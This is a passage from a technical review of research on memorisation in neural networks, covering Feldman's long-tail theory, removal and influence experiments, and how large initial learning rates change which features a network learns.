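A subpopulation of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The denominator of $\tau_1$ is the average of this probability without the factor $n$, and the numerator averages the same quantity multiplied by $\alpha$. So $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once, which is also the average share of the test data that each supplies. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations that appeared twice, three times and so on.

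Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, and 20% of the data comes from 10,000 rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. The other 80% comes from common subpopulations that appear many times. A rare subpopulation appears once on average, but the counts vary by chance. Each one appears exactly once with probability $(1 - 1/50{,}000)^{49{,}999} \approx 0.37$, so about 3,680 of the rare subpopulations appear once. About as many never appear, and the remaining 2,640 or so appear at least twice.

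The 3,680 subpopulations seen once in training make up 3,680/50,000 = 7.4% of the test data. If there are ten equally common classes and the network guesses on these subpopulations, it gets 90% of their test examples wrong and loses 6.6 percentage points of accuracy. Memorising the 3,680 labels avoids that loss. The network still has to guess on the 7.4% of test data from subpopulations that never appeared in training, which is why opt isn't zero.

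Feldman also calculates the error from not fitting one-offs when subpopulation frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the training examples are one-offs, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. In a ten-class problem, not fitting them adds about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable test error of about 15%.

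Nearly all of the extra test error from not memorising comes from subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$. Much more common ones appear many times in the training set, so no single label matters much. Much rarer ones can fill the training set with one-off examples, but they hardly ever recur at test time. Feldman proves that the extra error is negligible if no subpopulation has a frequency within a wide enough range around $1/n$, however many one-off examples there are.

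More data can therefore remove the need to memorise a particular example. With 500,000 training examples, each rare subpopulation above would appear about ten times, and only four or five of the 10,000 would appear exactly once. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) describes later theorems in which additional data also gradually reduces how much a learner has to memorise. If the tail is long enough, though, examples from even rarer subpopulations need to be memorised instead.

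### Why useless memorisation comes along

It's impossible to tell from a single example how common its subpopulation is. Suppose that another 20% of the data in the worked example comes from outliers, which are subpopulations so rare that those in the training set will almost certainly never recur. The training set now has about 13,680 one-off examples, of which 3,680 are worth memorising and 10,000 are not. The value of $\tau_1$ drops to about 0.27/50,000, because it averages over both kinds. Fitting a random half of the one-offs gives only half of the benefit. To get all of it, the network has to memorise the 10,000 outliers too.

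The same applies to some wrong labels. To account for label noise, Feldman's Theorem 2.4 multiplies the expected test error that each unfitted example adds by a margin. The margin is the probability that the example's label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. If there are ten classes and a random label replaces one label in ten, the label on a one-off example is correct with probability 0.91 and each alternative has probability 0.01, so the margin is 0.90. The best policy is therefore still to fit every one-off example, including those with wrong labels. This doesn't apply to the mislabelled woodpecker, because the other woodpeckers show what its label should be.

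In Feldman's basic model, subpopulations are points without content, so nothing about a one-off example indicates whether it is useful. Real images contain more information, but it isn't settled whether networks use it. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment that removed the neurons associated with memorisation. The network could no longer classify noisy examples, but it also did worse on new data. However, *APEX* (2026) cites 2021 work by D'souza and colleagues in which atypical and noisy examples showed different learning dynamics. If the dynamics do differ, a training method could in principle make a network memorise one kind more than the other.

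### How a memorised label can help with new examples

Nobody will take exactly the same photograph of a puffin again, so memorising its label improves test accuracy only if it also changes the network's answers on other puffins seen from below. Feldman points out that changing a model's answers on only the training images would have practically no effect on test accuracy.

The general version of the theorem deals with this by adding a coupling strength, $\lambda_1$, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the network's predictions on a one-off training example match its predictions on new members of the same subpopulation. Not fitting the example then adds $\lambda_1 \tau_1$ to the expected test error. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has a coupling of 1 if each subpopulation forms a tight cluster. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain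 linear classifiers when the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples. For deep networks, Feldman argues only that they behave somewhat like these two kinds of classifier.

Coupling failed in Bayat and colleagues' linear model, which memorised exceptions through noise that no new example shared. Memorisation helps only if it relies on details that are rare in the training set but recur in new examples of the same kind.

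The theorem covers every training procedure, including training with a large learning rate. Suppose that, with full coupling, a large rate kept every memorisation score in the worked example at 0.5 or below. On a one-off example, the network would be right 10% of the time by guessing and at most another 50% of the time through memorisation. It would therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time, which would put its test error at least 0.4 × 7.4 ≈ 2.9 percentage points above that of the best possible procedure. A small learning rate isn't the best possible procedure either, so the large rate could still give higher test accuracy than the small one if it made fewer mistakes on common examples. The large rate could also avoid this extra error if it helped the network to predict rare labels from the rest of the training set.

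### Removing memorised images

The theory makes a prediction that Feldman and Zhang tested in 2020. If memorising rare images is beneficial, there should be training images that a network memorises and that also raise its accuracy on particular test images. They measured this effect, called influence, with a formula much like the memorisation score:

$$\text{infl}(\mathcal{A}, S, i, j) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(S)}\big[h(x'_j) = y'_j\big] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x'_j) = y'_j\big]$$

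This is how much likelier the network is to classify test image $x'_j$ correctly when training image $i$ was in the training set.

Feldman and Zhang used the same 2,000 ImageNet networks for the memorisation scores and the influence estimates. They trained each network on a random 70% of the images. Their error bound implies a standard deviation below 0.05 for each influence estimate. They also trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, and another 4,000 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

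They then removed the memorised images and retrained. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. Removing memorised images also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, though few MNIST digits had high scores. The gap on ImageNet is small, partly because a random 32% of the images includes about a third of the memorised ones.

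Feldman and Zhang got more specific evidence by searching for pairs of training and test images from the same class. In each pair, the training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
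| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the paired images looked alike and were unusual for their class. Most of the test images depended on a single training image each, as one would expect if that image were the only one from its subpopulation.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So the removed images had helped with the test images that resembled them and hardly at all with the rest. The drop probably overstates how much they would help on a new test set, because Feldman and Zhang chose them for their effect on this one.

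Most memorised images had no such partner. About 410,000 ImageNet training images had scores of at least 0.3, but at most 1,641 appear in the pairs. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images scored above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them appear in pairs. The others may have had effects too small or too spread out to reach the threshold, but the numbers are consistent with the prediction that a lot of useless memorisation accompanies the useful kind.

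These experiments used one learning-rate schedule per dataset, so they can't show how the rate affects memorisation. On CIFAR-100, the rate rose to 0.4, slightly higher than usual, and then fell steadily to zero. More than a third of the images still had memorisation scores above 0.25, so a network can memorise a lot even with a fairly large peak rate followed by annealing.

### Language tasks and image captions

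In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal experiment on three language tasks. The tasks were to classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative (SST-2), decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and identify the topic of a question and its answer (Yahoo! Answers). They fine-tuned a small pre-trained language model on 7,000 to 10,000 examples of each. They then used gradients and the Hessian to estimate how much the probability of an example's label would fall if training gave that example slightly less weight, which avoided retraining thousands of models.

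Removing the 30% of SST-2 sentences with the highest scores lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. On the other two tasks, removing the top-scoring examples also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

Zheng and Jiang could also check whether memorised sentences were atypical, because SST-2 has a label for each phrase. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative reviews were positive, but the figure was 36% in the most memorised tenth of these reviews and 15% in the least memorised tenth. One of the most memorised praises a film's "tremendous promise" before complaining about its clichés. In SNLI, a highly memorised example required the model to recognise an iPod as an mp3 player, a pair of terms that appeared only once in the training set.

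The film review also resembles a bias-conflicting example, since its opening words point to the wrong label. Removing such reviews could lower accuracy because the model no longer memorises their labels, or because it has fewer examples that train it to use the text after the opening praise. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

*Captured by Captions* (2025), a more recent study, found mixed results for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Removing up to 100 of the most memorised image-caption pairs gave higher accuracy on a later ImageNet task than removing random pairs. This advantage shrank as more pairs were removed, and it reversed somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs. The paper's explanation is that many of the most memorised pairs have inaccurate captions. The memorised pairs ranked below these were more useful than random ones, so the value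 of memorised data depends partly on how many errors it contains.

### Combining memorised examples

In Feldman's theory, memorising a rare example helps a model with new examples of the same kind. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that memorisation can also help with combinations of rare things that never appeared together in training.

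The model is linear. Each input is a list of $d$ features, each equal to −1, 0 or +1. Feature $i$ is non-zero with probability $p_i$, which follows a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ now stands for how steeply the probabilities fall. Each input has about $s$ non-zero features on average. The label is a weighted sum of the features, sometimes with random noise. Among the rules that fit the $n$ training examples as closely as possible, training finds the one with the smallest weights. There are far more features than examples.

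The proof relies on many training examples containing only common features, which is enough to work out the weights of those features exactly if there is no noise. Most of the other examples contain just one rare feature, so subtracting the common part from the label gives that feature's weight. For example, if the common features add up to 2 and the label is 5, the rare feature must contribute 3. If a second rare feature contributes −1 in another example, the model can predict 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 for a new input with both rare features and the same common part, even though each rare feature appeared only once in training and they never appeared together.

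For noiseless labels and $\alpha > 1$, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.99, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

$$s\left(\frac{\ln^2 d}{ns}\right)^{1 - 1/\alpha}.$$

The bound holds for ordinary test data. It also holds when every test input contains a chosen set of rare features, as long as the set comes from a group that includes nearly all the features seen in training. With $\alpha = 2$ and everything else fixed, a hundred times as much data makes the bound ten times smaller.

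Noisy labels make the memorised weights less accurate. A weight learned from a single example includes that example's noise, which has variance $\sigma^2$, so combining $t$ such features gives a squared error of about $\sigma^2 t$, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof for noisy labels also requires the frequencies to fall faster, with $\alpha > 2$.

Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks on sums of three handwritten digits. They replaced a few of the digits with ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and gave each character a value from 0 to 9. Each character image appeared once in training. The test inputs contained two of these images, a combination that never occurred in training. Three of the networks processed each image separately, then combined the results by adding them or passing them through one or two further layers. The fourth mixed the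 three images together from its first layer. To suppress memorisation, Zhou and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

| Network | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, added up | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, one further layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate images, two further layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images mixed from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

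Without weight decay, all four networks had a training loss of 0.0023 or less, so they had memorised the characters about equally well. Only the networks that kept the images separate could combine what they had memorised.

With weight decay, training loss stayed below 0.06 but test loss rose sharply in those three networks. This fits the idea that memorisation made the combinations possible, but weight decay constrains everything a network learns, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference. The test also reused the same ten character images, so it shows that networks can combine memorised items, but not whether they would recognise a new drawing of a character they had seen once.

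Every rare feature in the linear model contributes to the label, so learning its weight is always worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues accept that memorisation can harm composition if rare features are spurious or examples are mislabelled.

### Does the benefit come from memorising?

Removing a training example prevents the network from memorising its label, but also from learning anything else from it. Comparing with random removal controls for the size of the training set, but not for how much the network can learn from each example. The CIFAR-100 pairs are better evidence, because nearly all the lost accuracy was on test images that looked like the removed ones. A more direct test is to keep all the data and suppress memorisation.

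*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* uses a training penalty to discourage memorisation. An extra output layer is trained to predict a random label attached to each training image, which is possible only if the network's internal features identify the image. The penalty changes those features so that the extra layer fails. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even mild penalties lowered test accuracy, although training accuracy didn't change. Two kinds of network gave the same result on CIFAR-100, so the difference between the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 results seems to come from the data.

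The penalty also hurt rare classes most. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with few training images for some classes, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Classes with more images sometimes improved. This agrees with Feldman's account, in which memorisation matters most where examples are scarce.

The gain on ImageNet is harder to reconcile with the removal experiment, where removing memorised images hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. One possible explanation is that memorised images are useful to train on, but help more when the network learns what they share with other images than when it memorises their labels. Another is that the penalty doesn't eliminate memorisation. Applying it to the last layer moved some of the memorisation to earlier layers, while applying it to every layer suppressed memorisation much more thoroughly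 but no longer improved accuracy. The gain therefore doesn't show that a network without memorisation would do better on ImageNet.

Near-duplicates make memorisation look more beneficial than it is. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, especially in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the influences they found were below that level, so duplicates explain only part of the result. Similarly, in the 2026 experiments, the penalty did less harm on a version of CIFAR-100 that replaces the duplicated test images with new ones.

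Differentially private training provides another test, because it limits how much any single example can affect the finished network and so limits memorisation. Feldman cites a 2017 comparison in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a set of photographed house numbers. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) concludes that a common version of the method, which clips large gradients and adds noise, suppresses memorisation and is particularly harmful on long-tailed data. Clipping and noise can also interfere with learning common patterns, so private training probably reduces accuracy by more than giving up memorisation alone would.

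### How stable are the scores?

Memorisation scores are quite stable when averaged over enough networks. If they were mostly chance, removing high-scoring examples would mean little. Feldman and Zhang ran their CIFAR-100 procedure twice, with 2,000 networks each time, and found nearly the same memorised images. The runs produced 1,095 and 1,062 influential pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other. Different network designs also gave largely consistent results, especially when their accuracy was similar. For language models, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that rankings from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with rankings from the full set of 400.

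Memorisation in a single network is less predictable. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) planted unusual examples in the training data and used a different measure of memorisation. For the same example, the measure was positive in some training runs and negative in others. So a particular network may not have memorised an example, even if that example has a high score.

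Scores also depend on the rest of the dataset. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that they vary with the number of classes, the number of examples and the design of the network. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed how much they can change when other examples are removed from the training set. They used an attack designed to detect whether an image was in the training set. This attack works best on images the network has memorised.

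The attack identified 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images while wrongly flagging 0.01% of the others. Carlini and colleagues calculated that without the 5,000 most vulnerable images, the attack should have identified 0.1% of the remaining training images. When they removed those images and retrained, it identified 0.6%, because images that had been safe became vulnerable. For ten of the most affected images, removing 25 chosen images produced more than half of the increase in vulnerability. Adding 5,000 unrelated images with random labels didn't reverse the effect, so the cause wasn't simply that the network had more room to memorise.

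When a network is retrained without the images it memorised, it starts to memorise other images instead. This fits the idea of subpopulations. If a training set has two images of puffins seen from below and one is removed, the other becomes the only example of its kind. It also limits what removal experiments can show, because the retrained network is still memorising.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* raises a deeper objection, that the score mostly measures whether a network can classify an image without training on it. Two near-identical images that resemble no others would both get low scores even if the network had stored both, because training on either one is enough to classify the other. On CIFAR-100, the score correlated at only 0.08 with how well the extra layer could recover an image's random label. Both measures were stable, so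 they appear to capture different things. A training method could lower one without lowering the other, so whether large learning rates reduce memorisation may depend on which measure is used.

### When the tail is missing at test time

The theorem assumes that rare subpopulations are as common in the test data as in the training data. If those in the worked example were ten times rarer at test time, memorising the one-offs would raise accuracy by 0.66 percentage points instead of 6.6. If they never appeared, memorisation would not help, and it could still do harm by letting the network keep a spurious feature. Even when the training and test data match, the benefit is small if rare subpopulations make up little of the data. In MNIST, for example, only 33 of the 10,000 test images depended strongly on a memorised training image.

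Conversely, some test sets contain rare cases more often than the training data does. ImageNet-LT makes certain classes rare in training but leaves the test set unchanged, so mistakes on those classes lower accuracy more than they would if the test data were equally skewed. Every test input in Zhou and colleagues' Omniglot experiment contained two characters that the network had seen only once in training. Such tests are good for checking whether a network can use what it has memorised, but they overstate how much memorisation would improve its accuracy on data where rare cases stay rare.

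## The CIFAR-10 patch experiment: how the initial learning rate changes what is learned first

The learning rate plays no part in Feldman's long-tail theory and hardly any in the linear models of spurious features, where training reaches the same solution at any learning rate for which it converges. A neural network's loss has many minima, and what the network learns early can determine which one it reaches. The learning rate can therefore affect the trained network by changing what it learns first. Li, Wei and Ma (2020), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, proved a theorem to this effect and tested the idea by adding small patches to photographs. Their paper first appeared in 2019 and its experiments are small by today's standards, but later researchers have often built on it or disputed it.

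Li and colleagues wanted to explain a familiar pattern in training curves. They trained a WideResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with an initial learning rate of either 0.1 or 0.01. For the first 60 epochs (passes through the training set), the network with the small rate was ahead on both training and validation images. Then they lowered (annealed) both rates, and the network with the large initial rate overtook it, reaching a final validation accuracy of 90.4% compared with 84.9%.

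### Two kinds of pattern

Suppose two kinds of pattern reveal the label, one linear and one nonlinear. A weighted sum of the inputs can detect the linear pattern, but this pattern is so noisy that finding the right weights takes many examples. The nonlinear pattern has very little noise, so a few examples are enough to learn it, but no weighted sum can detect it. Of 50,000 training examples, 10,000 contain only the linear pattern, 10,000 contain only the nonlinear one, and 30,000 contain both.

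With a small learning rate, the network quickly learns the nonlinear pattern. It then classifies the 30,000 mixed examples correctly, so their gradients shrink and they contribute little to further training. The network then has only 10,000 examples, 20% of the total, from which to learn the noisy linear pattern.

With a large learning rate, the network can't learn the nonlinear pattern at first. It learns the linear pattern from all 40,000 examples (0.8N) that contain it. After annealing, it learns the nonlinear pattern from the 10,000 examples it still gets wrong, which is plenty for a pattern with so little noise.

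In the theorem, the nonlinear pattern consists of three nearly identical directions, $z-\zeta$, $z$ and $z+\zeta$. The middle one is labelled +1 and the outer two −1. A linear score at $z$ is the average of the scores at $z-\zeta$ and $z+\zeta$, so it can't be positive at $z$ and negative at both of the others. A network needs only two neurons to classify all three correctly. One switches on for $z-\zeta$ but not for $z$, the other switches on for $z+\zeta$ but not for $z$, and each lowers the score when it is on.

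The formal version uses more extreme proportions than 20% and 60%. Let $d$ be the number of inputs that carry the linear pattern, and let the number of training examples be $N = d/\kappa^2$ for some small $\kappa$. The share of examples with only the linear pattern is about $p = \kappa^2/2$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, there are 100,000 examples, of which about 500 contain only the linear pattern. A network that learns the linear pattern from those examples alone has to find 1,000 weights from about 500 examples.

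Li and colleagues prove the following bounds on the test error:

$$\text{large rate, then annealed: at most } O\!\left(p\,\kappa \log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon_1}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{small rate: at least } \Omega(p)$$

$O$ and $\Omega$ hide constant factors, and $\varepsilon_1$ sets how closely the network must fit the linear pattern before annealing. The small-rate network misclassifies a constant fraction of the test examples that have only the linear pattern. For the annealed network, that fraction is smaller by a factor of about $\kappa$. These examples are rare, so the two networks' average test errors differ by at most about half a percentage point in the example above. The theorem is about a small group on which the small-rate network does much worse, like the worst group in Waterbirds.

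### Why noise delays the nonlinear pattern

In the theorem, training adds random noise to every gradient, as a simplified version of mini-batch noise. The learning rate multiplies this noise, while weight decay slowly removes what has built up in the weights. At a large learning rate, new noise replaces old noise quickly. For any input, each neuron is either on or off, and the noise keeps changing which neurons are on.

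The network can still learn the linear pattern. The same weighted sum works whichever neurons are on, so progress adds up from step to step. The nonlinear pattern needs neurons that respond differently to nearly identical inputs. Few neurons do so at any moment, and the noise soon replaces them with others, so the network never builds up a stable response.

If $g$ is the part of the network's output that depends on the nonlinear pattern, then before annealing

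$$\big|\,g(z+\zeta) + g(z-\zeta) - 2g(z)\,\big| \;\leq\; \tilde{O}\big(d^{-1/4}\big),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ also hides logarithmic factors. The left-hand side measures how sharply the output bends between the three points, and it is zero for a straight line. Storing an odd label requires this kind of sharp bend, and the theorem shows that noise can prevent it even without a cap on sharpness.

Training at the large rate therefore reaches a plateau. The network fits every example that contains the linear pattern, but gives the correct label of every other example a probability of about 0.5, so each of those has a loss of about $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If those examples make up 20% of the data, the average loss levels off near 0.14. After annealing, few neurons switch on or off, so the network can learn the nonlinear pattern. Li and colleagues prove that it also keeps the linear pattern.

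The proof covers a very wide two-layer network with separate weights for the two patterns, and an extension covers a convolutional network that shares weights between them. The added noise has the same strength in every direction throughout training, whereas real mini-batch noise depends on the training data and shrinks as the network fits the data. The "large" learning rate is large only relative to the small one and stays low enough for stable training, so the theorem doesn't cover the edge of stability.

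### Adding a patch to CIFAR-10

To test the idea on photographs, Li and colleagues added a 7 × 7 pixel patch to the centre of some CIFAR-10 images. About 20% of the training images were ordinary photographs, 16% contained only a patch on an empty background, and 64% contained both a photograph and a patch. The photographs correspond to the linear pattern, since they vary a lot and take many examples to learn.

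The patch serves as the nonlinear pattern. Li and colleagues made every patch from the same random block of pixels by adding or subtracting a much fainter block specific to the class. Because the faint block can be either added or subtracted, it is hard to identify the class from it with a linear rule. The patches vary so little that a network can quickly learn all ten classes.

Li and colleagues trained one network at a learning rate of 0.1, cut to 0.004 at epoch 30, and another at 0.004 throughout. The small-rate network learned to classify the patch-only images very quickly, while the large-rate network learned them only after the cut. They then tested both networks on ordinary photographs and compared them with networks trained without any patches. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

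| Training data | Small rate | Large rate, then annealed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 photographs, no patches | 65 | 76 |
| 50,000 photographs, most with patches | 69.9 | 87.6 |
| 50,000 photographs, no patches | 83 | 90 |

The large-rate network did better in every row, so its lead in the middle row alone would prove little. The differences within each column are more informative: adding patches lowered the small-rate network's accuracy by 13 points and the large-rate network's by about 2. At the small rate, training on 50,000 photographs instead of 10,000 raised accuracy by 18 points without patches, but by only about 5 points when most of the photographs had them. With patches, the small-rate network trained on all 50,000 photographs but performed as though it had learned from little more than 10,000.

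If noise delays learning the patch, then adding noise in another way should help a network trained with a small learning rate. Li and colleagues added random noise just before each activation function and reduced it during training. The network then learned the patch only after they reduced the noise, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 69.9% to 81.4%.

The same treatment also helped on ordinary CIFAR-10, with no patches. Accuracy at the small rate rose 4.72 points, from 84.93% to 89.65%, close to the large rate's 90.41%. This result, from a single run with a tuned noise level, supports the idea that noise accounts for much of the benefit of a large rate. Because noise helped even without patches, part of the 11-point gain on the patched data could come from a general benefit of noise rather than from learning the patch later.

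### In what sense the patch is spurious

The patch predicts the label in training, so it is a spurious feature if the test images are ordinary photographs without patches, and a core feature if they have patches. Li and colleagues tested on both kinds of image. On those with patches, the annealed network scored 95.4% and the small-rate network 92.8%.

The annealed network must have learned the patch, because 95.4% is more than the 90% it could reach from photographs alone. The large initial rate delayed the learning of this spurious feature but did not prevent it. When the network began to learn the patch, it already classified most of the photographs correctly, and it kept that ability.

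The patch also never indicates the wrong label, in training or in testing, whereas the background in Waterbirds is misleading on half of the test images. A comparable test would use images such as a frog with the patch for "truck". The annealed network might well misclassify them, since it has learned both features and the experiment doesn't show which one would determine its prediction when they conflict. Learning-rate sweeps on datasets with misleading features test this more directly.

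Li and colleagues describe the small-rate network as memorising the patch, but this isn't memorisation in Feldman's sense. About 4,000 training images in each class carry patches built from the same faint block. If one of these images were removed, the network could still learn the patch from the others, so that image's memorisation score would be close to zero. The experiment shows that a large rate can delay the learning of a shared feature, but not that it makes a network less likely to store individual examples.

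### Noisy examples and complex patterns

*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing the storage of individual examples. The paper proposes that a large initial rate keeps a network from memorising noisy data and that lowering the rate lets it learn complex patterns. It tests this on an artificial dataset of ten categories in which each pattern is a colour. Half of the examples use simple patterns, with 10 colours per category, and half use complex ones, with 100.

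A WideResNet learned the simple patterns quickly at the large initial rate, and its accuracy on the complex ones jumped each time the rate fell. Without added noise, a constant small rate gave about the same final accuracy, so starting with a large rate seemed only to save time. When You et al. made 10% of the data noisy, the network that started at a large rate fitted less of the noise and did better on the complex patterns than the one trained at a small rate throughout.

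The two halves of this dataset contain the same number of examples, so each of the 1,000 complex patterns appears about a tenth as often as each of the 100 simple ones. At a constant large rate, the network would have resisted the noise but also failed on many of these rare, correctly labelled examples. Annealing let it learn the rare patterns and keep much of its resistance to noise. This is evidence that a schedule can be more selective than a single rate, at least when the rare patterns recur often enough for the network to learn them. The dataset had no one-off examples like the puffin seen from below.

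You et al. also studied what a network learns from real photographs after the learning rate is lowered. They trained an image network on ImageNet, lowered the rate twice, and saved a copy from each of the three stages. They then tested how well each copy's features transferred to other tasks by training only a new final layer. The second reduction raised accuracy by 6.6 points on ImageNet but by only 2.2 on a collection of general objects, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a collection of sketches. The gains after the first reduction had transferred somewhat better. The network therefore learned features later in training that were more specific to ImageNet photographs, though the experiment can't separate complex features from spurious ones or from stored examples.

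You et al. found that annealing hardly helped in full-batch training on CIFAR-10. They reasoned that such training either converges smoothly or diverges, so there is no oscillation for a lower learning rate to reduce. That explanation is dated, because Cohen et al. later showed that full-batch training commonly oscillates at the edge of stability without diverging. The finding itself still fits the idea that annealing helps mainly when there is mini-batch noise.

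Networks don't always learn noise last, either. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers, and found that the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones early in training. This happened with several training algorithms, including SGD, and on handwritten digits with full-batch training. The gap was larger when there were fewer wrong answers. So a large initial learning rate won't always protect a network from noise by giving it time to learn the real pattern first.

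### Initial rates that are too small or too large

Li and colleagues compared two rates, so their results don't show how large a "large" rate should be. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) tried a wide range in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* Rates are hard to compare because most modern networks normalise their internal signals. In these networks, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but makes each step smaller relative to the weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues held the overall size of the weights fixed to keep the effective rate constant.

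They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at one constant rate, then either continued at a small rate or averaged the weights from several later epochs. The results depended on the initial rate as follows:

- At low rates, training converged. Continuing at an even smaller rate made no noticeable difference, and the final accuracy was below the best available.
- At rates just above the point where training stops converging, the loss levelled off and fluctuated. These rates gave the best final accuracy, and it hardly mattered which small rate came next.
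- At higher rates the loss also levelled off, but the final accuracy was worse, and it depended on what came next. Lowering the rate gradually, through the best range, repaired much of the damage.
- At the highest rates, the network did no better than guessing until the rate came down.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues built an artificial task with 16 features, each of which was enough to identify the label alone. They tested the trained networks on inputs where only one feature carried any information. Networks trained at a low learning rate had similarly poor accuracy on all 16 features. Those trained in the best range relied heavily on a few features and did well. As the rate rose above that range, the networks gradually lost the ability to use any of the features.

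For photographs, the researchers split each image into bands of detail, from the overall background colour to the finest texture, and tested the networks on one band at a time. Networks trained at low rates used the bands roughly equally, relying slightly more on background colour and coarse shapes. Those trained at rates in the best range relied much more on medium-scale detail, which earlier research had linked to good generalisation. A more conventional ResNet-18, trained with the usual data augmentation and no constraint on its weights, showed a similar pattern.

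Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out that this result doesn't fit the view that a large learning rate favours easy features. Background colour is surely easier to pick up than medium-scale detail, yet the networks trained in the best range relied on it less. The two results may be compatible, since Li and colleagues define "easy" as what a linear rule can fit, and an image band that looks simple may not be easy in that sense.

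All 16 features in the artificial task were equally useful in training and at test time, so the task doesn't show how a network would choose between a core feature and a spurious one. Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a few features is risky if one of them turns out to be spurious. They add that the relation between learning rate and accuracy may be more complex where memorisation is useful. They assume that large rates make memorisation less likely, but they didn't measure this.

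### How oscillation can strengthen a weak feature

A large rate can change what a network learns through oscillation as well as noise. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, studied a two-layer network trained on squared error. Every example contains a weak feature, such as the shape of an object, and most also contain a strong feature, such as the background. They prove that with a small rate, the network learns the strong feature and very little of the weak one. The network then fails on new examples where the strong feature is missing. It learns both features when the rate is large enough to make training oscillate.

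With a single training example, each step multiplies the weight on a feature by a factor that depends on the current error and the feature's squared length. At a small learning rate, the strong feature's weight grows until the prediction is right. The error has then vanished, so the weak feature's weight stops growing.

At a large learning rate, the prediction keeps overshooting, so the weights alternately grow and shrink. Suppose the strong feature's weight grows by a half and then shrinks by a third. Since 1.5 × 0.667 ≈ 1, it returns to the same value every two steps. If the weak feature has a tenth of the squared length, its weight changes by a tenth as much, growing by 5% and then shrinking by 3.3%. Since 1.05 × 0.967 ≈ 1.015, it gains about 1.5% every two steps and doubles in fewer than 100 steps.

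Unlike in the patch experiment, where the large learning rate delayed learning of the spurious feature, the network here learns the spurious feature straight away at either rate. The large rate instead keeps training from stopping before the network has learned the core feature. This effect depends on persistent errors, which squared error produces more readily than cross-entropy. Lu and colleagues chose squared error partly because it makes the effects of a large rate easier to identify.

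### Do large steps lead to sparse features?

Sadrtdinov and colleagues' finding that networks specialise in a few features resembles an earlier claim by Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*. They call features sparse when only a small share of a layer's neurons respond to any given input, counting near-duplicate neurons as one. In a deep image network, this share was typically 50–60% after training at a small learning rate and 10–20% at a larger one. On CIFAR-100, in a basic set-up without data augmentation, the test error was 60% with the small rate and 35% with the large one.

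In their explanation, the loss plateaus at a large learning rate because the weights bounce from one side of a valley to the other. Mini-batch noise grows with the loss, so it stays strong throughout the plateau. This noise gradually removes activity that the network doesn't need to fit the data, while the gradient maintains the activity it does need. When the learning rate falls, the network fits the data with the activity that remains.

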